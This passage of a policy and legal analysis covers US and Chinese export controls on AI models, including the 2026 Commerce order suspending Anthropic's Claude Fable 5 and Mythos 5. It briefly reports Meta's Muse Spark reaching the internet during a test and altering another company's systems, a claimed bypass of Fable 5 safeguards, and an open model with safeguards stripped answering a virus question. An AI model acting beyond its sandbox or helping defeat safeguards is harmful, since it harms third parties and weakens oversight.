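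These reasons rest on BIS's judgement about the models of January 2025, not on the Constitution, and a later government could reverse that judgement if open models became more dangerous. BIS did not say that the First Amendment protected the release of weights, or that the agency lacked the power to control published files. Paragraph (c) would have made the second claim hard to defend.

The two rules treat similar files differently. Gun files and model weights both make a machine do something, and both spread easily once they are online. BIS thought it knew what people would make with a gun file. Weights have many uses, most of them harmless, so a ban would have deprived the public of much more. States had also been going to court since July 2018 to keep gun files off the internet, and they would have objected even more strongly if BIS had left the files uncontrolled.

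### From non-enforcement to removal

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and meant to replace it. This did not rescind the rule, although people often say that the government rescinded it in early 2025. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes BIS's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and notes that the formal rescission was still to come.

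BIS's announcement contributed to the confusion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found two versions, one saying that the department had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May 2026 requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year later. The Commerce Department told GAO that the text would remain in the regulations until it finished making a new rule.

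GAO also decided that the press release was a rule, because the department had used it to tell a whole industry that companies could ignore their obligations. The department should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The department disagreed, saying it had announced a choice about how to use its enforcement staff.

For 18 months, the regulations required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, while BIS said it would not enforce the requirement. A company that relied on that statement had only a press release to protect it if BIS changed its position.

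The formal repeal took two attempts. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS withdrew it on 13 March.

BIS finally removed 4E091 through an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule becomes binding before BIS takes comments on it, and the comment period for this one is 60 days. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the other provisions on weights that the rule removed: the one on models trained abroad, a warning to cloud companies that train models for foreign-owned customers, and the definition of "model weights". Gayed writes that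 BIS rescinded the entire Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says "most" of it, which is more accurate. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of one of its chip rules, neither of which concerns weights.

The November rule was mainly a response to companies based in China renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also needs a licence to ship such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned.

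BIS had long taken a similar position on software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS advised that a foreigner who used a program on an American server did not receive an export, provided they could not download the program and got no code or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows the freedom to offer remote access but does not end it.

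The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which does not mention weights. BIS's recorded objections in 2025 were to the Diffusion Rule as a whole, so it is unclear whether officials had come to think that controlling closed weights was a mistake or simply removed that control along with the rest. They can still restrict a closed model without a list entry by naming the recipient or sending the developer an is-informed letter.

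### Open weights in December 2026

No US export rule requires a developer to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. This was true even while 4E091 existed, so its removal changed the rules only for closed models.

The federal government has also reportedly left open models out of its main safety programme, a voluntary review of new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models from US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reads the exemption as covering Chinese models too. Without the text, outsiders cannot check which reading is right. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also doubts that the review is really voluntary,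 since a company that refuses has to worry about export controls.

According to MacCarthy, the exemption followed an industry campaign. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia, whose chips many people use to run open models, and a new group called the Little Tech Association defended open weights. They had opposed a ban and apparently got more than they sought, since open weights were also exempted from review.

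One argument against restricting open weights rests on the benefits that BIS listed in 2025. Many American start-ups now build on Chinese open models, which they can modify and run on their own or rented machines, so a ban would hurt them directly. Opponents of a ban also argue that it would not work. MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, who reports on AI, as saying that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so law-abiding companies would lose access while criminals abroad would still download the file.

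MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be "a terrible idea". But he wants them to go through the same review as closed ones, and he wants the government to be able to ban a model that fails. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, a closed model, an outside tester's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be strange for this plan to excuse the newer model from testing.

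Defenders of the exemption reply that testing an open model achieves little, because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model altered in this way a question about making a dangerous virus, and it answered. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but understates the difference, since a company can cut off a customer who misuses its service but not someone who has the file. The better reply is that a review could test the model with its safeguards removed, and so measure the capabilities a determined user would have.

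On enforcement, MacCarthy notes that most people get open weights from a few platforms such as Hugging Face, or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, and US law can reach many of these. He compares a ban to gun control, which does not disarm every criminal but still makes guns harder to get. The history of gun files offers mixed evidence on whether such a ban would work. The State Department could not retrieve the Liberator files, and the FGC-9 spread from outside its reach, but Defense Distributed did put its library behind a customer check. A large model should be somewhat easier to contain than a gun design, which is a small file that can be made on a cheap printer. The biggest open models fill many disks and need expensive servers. Smaller models need less storage and computing power, and a foreign government could afford the servers for large ones.

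Chinese models raise a separate difficulty, because export law governs what leaves the United States. If a laboratory in Beijing posts weights on a Chinese server, an American who downloads them is importing them. The Commerce Department could put the laboratory on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to it, but this would not make the download illegal. To stop Americans from using the model, the government would need another power, such as the one it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of entering the American market, and hopes this would also give China a reason to cooperate. In early November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open weights could be implemented at all.

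To control weights that American developers publish, BIS could add a paragraph to section 734.7 for weights above some threshold, much as it added paragraph (c) for gun files. The export control statute would let it do so without asking for comments first. The hard part would be defining which weights the rule covers. "Ready for insertion" into a machine identifies gun files fairly well, but every set of weights is ready to run, so the definition would depend entirely on the threshold. In 2025, the only measure BIS offered was a count of training operations, which it called a proxy. The new paragraph would also invite the First Amendment challenge that the courts have so far avoided for gun files.

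## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending the company an is-informed letter, which takes effect on receipt. The department did not add the models to the control list or change the rules on publication. Anthropic kept the weights of both models secret, so customers could only send prompts and read the answers. To restrict that access, the government had to treat using a program on someone else's computer as an export.

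### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' reprint of its story, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the main instruction. Anthropic needed an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The order also covered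 Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States.

Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so that night it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them.

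On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own. The annex covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A Canadian engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 only if they worked for Anthropic or an approved organisation. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of approved partners. The government had asked it to limit the release, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

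On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He wrote in the withdrawal letter that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research.

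Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 became available again to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about the rest, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

### The dispute over the safeguards

On the first day, an administration official gave Axios the government's account (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said that another company had claimed it could bypass the safeguards, and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The administration wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The official said the bypass affected Mythos, but later accounts from both sides concern Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser,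 thought the failure serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety.

Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, had found a narrow weakness that exposed only routine defensive work. It repeated the tests on less capable models, including some of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that these models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests.

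These tests support Anthropic's claim about the particular method in Amazon's report. They are weaker evidence of what a more skilful attacker might have got out of Fable 5, since Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release with fewer safeguards.

The government has not published its own evidence. In July a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The centre may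 have thought the model too dangerous even with strong safeguards, but outsiders cannot check this.

Hoefer (2026) mentions another possible motive in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. One news report, based on a single source, suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government never raised this concern with the company.

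Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks the dispute was about what should trigger a control. Anthropic argued that restricting Fable 5 achieved little because other models could do the same things, much as Karn had argued that foreigners could already get the algorithms on his disk. A government can instead restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not other available models have it too. This approach is easier to administer and avoids waiting until the harm is irreversible, but nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous. Lutnick did not say which approach he was taking.

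### The two legal grounds

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used is-informed letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers. The department keeps them private and often follows them with a broader public rule. Such letters are a sensible way to stop a shipment that would leave before BIS could write a rule. The June letter, however, covered every foreign person.

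Such letters also go through much less review inside government than usual. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they did not have to approve an is-informed letter. No interagency review took place before the order to Anthropic.

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 export control statute and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A new frontier model is a plausible example. The provision is not limited to particular countries, so it could support a worldwide licence requirement.

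But it applies only to technologies that the government has first identified through a process involving other agencies and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. Kessler's testimony suggests that Lutnick had not followed it.

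The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a more public alternative. BIS could identify the technical features that worried it and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that every developer would know which models needed a licence.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The section covers anything subject to the EAR, so Lutnick did not need to rely on ECCN 4E091, the closed-weights entry that BIS had stopped enforcing. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to support cyberattacks gives the claimed risk some factual basis.

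The provision is a poor basis for an order against every foreign person, since a Canadian programmer and a British safety tester do not work for Chinese military intelligence. The government's best reply is that the section also covers diversion, and someone in Toronto could lend a password to someone in Beijing. But American customers could do the same, and they did not need a licence. That risk would justify strict customer checks more easily than a ban on Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

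Both provisions give the department power over exports, re-exports and transfers. Even if the provisions fit perfectly, the order could apply to ordinary customers only if using the models remotely counted as one of these.

### Whether answering a prompt is a release

The order is easiest to defend as it applies to the weights, because sending them abroad would be an ordinary export and giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a deemed export. But Rozenshtein points out that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would not have affected customers, and it might have denied access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

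Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and say the ban shut most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models. They cite a figure of up to 70 per cent for the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories. Their claim overstates the effect, because the order applied to only one company and did not cover US citizens or permanent residents, which many people born abroad now are.

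The order is harder for the government to justify as it applies to customers. BIS had considered similar services in three advisory opinions, which are its formal answers to companies' questions. They covered rented computing power (2009), cloud providers' foreign staff (2011), and software that customers used on a provider's servers (2014). Mayer Brown reads them as consistently treating remote access as not an export unless the customer also receives technology or source code. Companies widely relied on the opinions, and all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. BIS can change its interpretation, but it applied a different one to Anthropic without first announcing a change.

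BIS's 2016 position that potential access is not a release supports the same conclusion. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but does not see its weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe the exchange as a release of the model.

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so a foreign colleague in Boston can receive a compiled program without triggering it. A customer of a hosted model doesn't even receive a copy, and it would be odd if this more limited access counted as a release. But the exclusion does not apply to exports to other countries, so for customers abroad Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on the advisory opinions and on the fact that the model stayed where it was.

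The government might reply that access to a model is equivalent to a release because of distillation, in which a foreign laboratory could ask the model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic would have found this argument awkward, because it had accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities in this way.

However, distillation does not give anyone the original weights, even if the copy works well. It is also hard to say when the release would happen, since a single answer contributes almost nothing to training another model. BIS did not treat object code as source code merely because someone could recover the source code with enough work, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, there is no reason to treat model access differently. Concern about distillation would also better justify restricting suspicious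 bulk use than banning a single question.

Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a model's answer can itself be technology under the EAR. The EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop or use the items it covers, which include software for cyberattacks. If a model explained how to build such software, the customer would receive that information in the answer, and nobody would need to show that the model's own workings had leaked.

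This is the government's strongest argument, because export law already treats people the same way. An American engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign client by phone has exported technology. The theory also gives a reason to distinguish AI models from the services in the advisory opinions. An accounting program rearranges the customer's own figures, whereas a model may provide knowledge the customer never had.

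But the theory supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. A translated menu, for example, is not technology for a cyberattack, and an answer that only repeats published information would normally fall outside the EAR. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without identifying any kind of answer or any controlled item that an answer might help someone build. Rozenshtein says a blanket ban would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could be trusted. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers the model has not yet given are only potential access.

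### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on this problem, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about the order on 30 June.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is reasonable evidence of what the House believed, but it has passed only one chamber and so has not changed the law, and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt about powers that an agency already has. The bill would also leave some of the order's problems unsolved. Even if remote access needed a licence, BIS would still have to justify applying the requirement to a particular model and to every foreign person.

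A second bill, introduced on 26 June, was based on a similar view of the law. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, wanted to stop Chinese companies from "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill concerned advanced chips in data centres and would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

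BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power instead controlled shipments of chips to the data centres, so BIS did not have to decide whether using a hosted model is an export.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic said the order was disproportionate but obeyed it and did not sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. According to the complaint, the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because Legion could not recover the competitive position it lost while the models were offline.

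Legion asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 statute. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the law on economic sanctions protects from government control. This argument was weaker because the 2018 statute, which Lutnick cited, has no such protection.

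Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on any of this. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of its lawyers as saying that the case "was never just about Legion" and that any company building on American AI faced the same threat. Legion could have argued that the dispute was unresolved because Lutnick could send another letter, but it no longer needed a court order to get its tools back. Karn had similarly let his case end once he could export his disk.

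If the case had continued, Legion would have faced limits on what a court could review. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets judges set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Section 4821 of title 50, part of the 2018 statute, exempts export control decisions from that kind of review. A challenger can still argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers, but courts accept such claims only in extreme cases. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass. A judge who thought BIS had merely misread the word "release" might not consider the mistake extreme enough.

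Constitutional claims would probably survive, as Karn's did when the statute barred his other arguments. A customer could claim that the order interfered with its speech. Anthropic could have claimed retaliation, as it did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts might have supported a retaliation claim but would not have proved it, since the Commerce Department could point to Amazon's report.

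In Anthropic's separate case about the Pentagon's supply-chain label, the government had to produce the record behind its decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes that record as "slim". Nobody outside the government has been able to examine the record behind the June letter in the same way.

The department therefore kept its interpretation without having to defend it in court. The President's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This reply gives companies good reason to join the voluntary system,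 because Kessler can send another letter.

### Publication and open weights

Lutnick's order restricted the use of a hosted service and the transfer of two secret models. It did not forbid anyone from publishing weights or research. Lutnick named the models but not the methods Anthropic used to train them, so the order did not test whether the government could censor a training report.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the publication exclusion because so many people could use the models. This argument seems unlikely to work because Anthropic had offered the public only a service, and customers could not copy the weights or pass them on. If Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to download, they would have fallen outside the EAR, and both of Lutnick's legal grounds would have been much harder to use. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within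 hours because it had kept the weights to itself.

Foreign developers of open models saw an advantage in the order. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after it and advertised that any company could run the model on its own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to the order. Training a frontier model takes far longer than a day, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the models. But it gave foreign customers a practical reason to want model weights that the US government could not disable.

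## China's 2026 draft controls on weights and training know-how

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft covers model weights and the know-how for training a large model, which is the kind of information a laboratory puts in a training report. The US Diffusion Rule's controls on models had covered only weights, and Lutnick's June letter had covered only two named models.

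### A draft list and a registration duty

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries have revised it several times since 2001. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published a draft of new entries and invited comments until 15 November. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. Neither the prohibitions nor the licence requirements apply until a formal revision of the catalogue takes effect.

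The same announcement created a duty to register exports, which took effect immediately. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first enter the deal in a ministry database, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. The duty applies when the owner transfers the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Exporters must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The announcement does not mention any approval, so exporters appear to need only to inform the government, not to get its permission. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

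The ministry's spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a published Q&A, that registration would help officials gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks. *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), China Money Network's summary of a newspaper report, cites trade lawyer Ting Peng's warning that the registration requirement could affect investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology deals.

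The ministry probably included changes of control because of Meta's deal to buy Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No Escape: China's 'AI Ban' Shakes the World"), traces the policy partly to Manus. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025 for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. A registration duty would let officials learn of such a sale before it happened.

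### What brings a model under the draft

The draft lists a large model's weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and architecture, and the know-how for training and running the model. A laboratory could therefore export controlled technology by explaining its methods to a foreign company, without handing over the weights.

These restrictions apply to a model that meets any one of three tests:

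- it took at least 10^26 operations, the same number as in the US entry 4E091
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights
- its capability has reached "a globally leading level (ranked in the top 10)", in Rong's account of the draft.

The first two tests can give different results. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, so they take much less computing to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the model would still meet the parameter test.

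The ranking test is the least predictable. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account that defended the draft in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What the 'China AI Ban' Is About"), identifies the ranking that officials would use. A developer can count its model's parameters before release but may not know how the model ranks until others have tested it. A model that ranks eighth in March may also rank fifteenth by August without having changed. Yuyuan Tantian presents the numerical tests as a way to spare companies from guessing what regulators want, which is fair for the first two tests but much less so for the ranking test.

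Some models would face controls whatever their size. The draft would prohibit exporting a model that provides a service and was trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in China's data security law, and would restrict one trained on the less sensitive "important data". It also has separate entries for agents, chips and computing clusters. An agent technology would be restricted if it could coordinate at least 60 agents at once and met specified standards for speed and consistency. It would be prohibited if it was mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft would also prohibit exporting AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

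### Publication and remote use

Announcement No. 48 excludes AI technology that is already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. This resembles the US publication exclusion, but the general US rule also lets a developer publish unpublished technology without permission. China's commerce ministry treats the open-source release of restricted technology as an export that needs a licence, although the licence would be automatic.

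The ministry intends such exports to go ahead more or less as soon as the exporter declares them, according to the spokesperson's explanation, reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The same treatment would apply when Chinese companies run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, carry out joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards.

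The closest American parallel is the old duty to email the government about encryption source code posted online. Under both rules, officials learn about a publication without normally stopping it. However, the Chinese rule uses an automatic licence, which the ministry could make harder to get without creating a new control.

The spokesperson said the main test for remote use was whether restricted technology moved out of China. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting it. The US Commerce Department had taken the opposite position in its June order on Anthropic's models. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, but a company using its own cloud servers there could get an automatic licence.

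The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. This exception is harder to reconcile with the ministry's main test, because a phone that runs a model offline must store its weights. Officials may think a version small enough for a phone reveals little about the original, but they have not defined "lightweight".

The table shows how these rules would apply to a Chinese company with a restricted model once the draft takes effect.

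| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers' prompts from its servers in China | No licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs a secret model on a foreign bank's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Sends a foreign customer weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

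In the 1990s the United States let cryptographers publish their papers but restricted finished encryption products. The Chinese ministry proposes almost the reverse for AI, controlling the technology behind a model but not most products made with it.

### A laboratory that wants to publish everything

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has trained a model with exactly 2 trillion parameters. It wants to post the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, along with a full training report covering the model's architecture, data, settings and failed experiments.

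Because the model meets the parameter test, the laboratory does not need to work out the model's ranking or count its training operations, but it does need to check whether the model was trained on core data. If it was, the draft would prohibit its export, and an automatic licence would presumably be unavailable. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, as saying that companies can seek licences for restricted technologies but cannot export prohibited ones.

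While the registration duty lasts, the laboratory should register before it posts the weights, because an open licence authorises people abroad to use them. The registration form suits this kind of release poorly, since a public download has no single recipient or destination. BIS's licences for gun files raise the same problem. The Chinese ministry seems to have found a way to register such releases. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. If so, the process took six days at most. Yuyuan Tantian did not name the models or say which of the tests they met.

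After the revised catalogue takes effect, the laboratory would need an automatic licence for the weights. Once it had posted them, anyone could pass them on without a licence.

The registration duty applies less clearly to the training report. The report would contain know-how that the draft lists, but publishing it does not transfer ownership of a method or put the laboratory under foreign control, and may not license anyone to use the method. The laboratory could therefore argue that it needs to register only the weights. Registering both would be safer, since the ministry can add to the situations covered.

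It is also unclear whether the report would qualify for an automatic licence later. The ministry promised one for open-sourcing AI technology, but mentioned academic papers only as a way technology had already become public. Officials could treat a report released with the weights as part of the same open-source release, which would be the sensible reading. A report published without weights or code would be harder to treat that way. The laboratory could not safely rely on the public-domain exclusion either, because its methods would still be secret when it decided to publish them. Chinese companies have apparently noticed such gaps, since the lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian said the companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions.

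### Whether large open releases will continue

Yuyuan Tantian wrote its defence because people in financial markets and foreign policy circles were asking whether China was about to stop exporting AI technology. The worry was reasonable because Chinese developers had been publishing some of their largest models, and a threshold of 2 trillion parameters seemed aimed at those models. Rong lists three models above that threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong thinks it meets the ranking test.

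Rong nevertheless expects little practical effect on models that are already open, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The public-domain exclusion does not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Caixin (财新网) likewise reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that earlier open releases were outside the controls and that later ones could get automatic licences. According to China Money Network, Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics told reporters that in most cases an export control was not a ban. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times quoted analysts who said that the list would not impede international exchange.

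On paper, the draft favours open releases over private exports. A company could get an automatic licence to publish its weights but would need an ordinary licence to install a secret model on one foreign customer's servers. This may encourage some developers to publish, though the draft does not make publishing easier than it was before 16 October, when these entries did not exist.

How long the arrangement lasts will depend on what the government wants from open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued two months before the draft that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping had called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster pointed out that open models had spread Chinese technology worldwide and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also helped Chinese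 laboratories that lacked the chips to both serve many customers and train their next models.

Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the government already monitors online life closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible reason. The draft fits this view, since it prohibits exports of AI for generating malicious code and restricts AI for finding vulnerabilities. A future open model that is very good at either task could face more scrutiny than its size alone would attract.

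The draft is therefore unlikely to end large open releases by itself, but it would help the ministry stop a particular one. Officials would know about the release in advance and could withhold the licence. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models could keep versions they had already downloaded, but might not get later ones.

The spokesperson said the revision was routine and not directed at any country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described it as part of China's competition with Washington. According to China Money Network, Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought that the revision showed how fragile the two countries' trade truce was and that the United States might retaliate. A trade dispute could therefore change how officials handle licences even if the models had become no more dangerous.

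### Control without a First Amendment

A US rule requiring a licence for training reports would probably face a challenge as a prior restraint, but a Chinese laboratory has no comparable protection. Although China's constitution promises freedom of speech, Chinese courts do not strike down laws or regulations for violating it. Webster assumes that the government can stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means".

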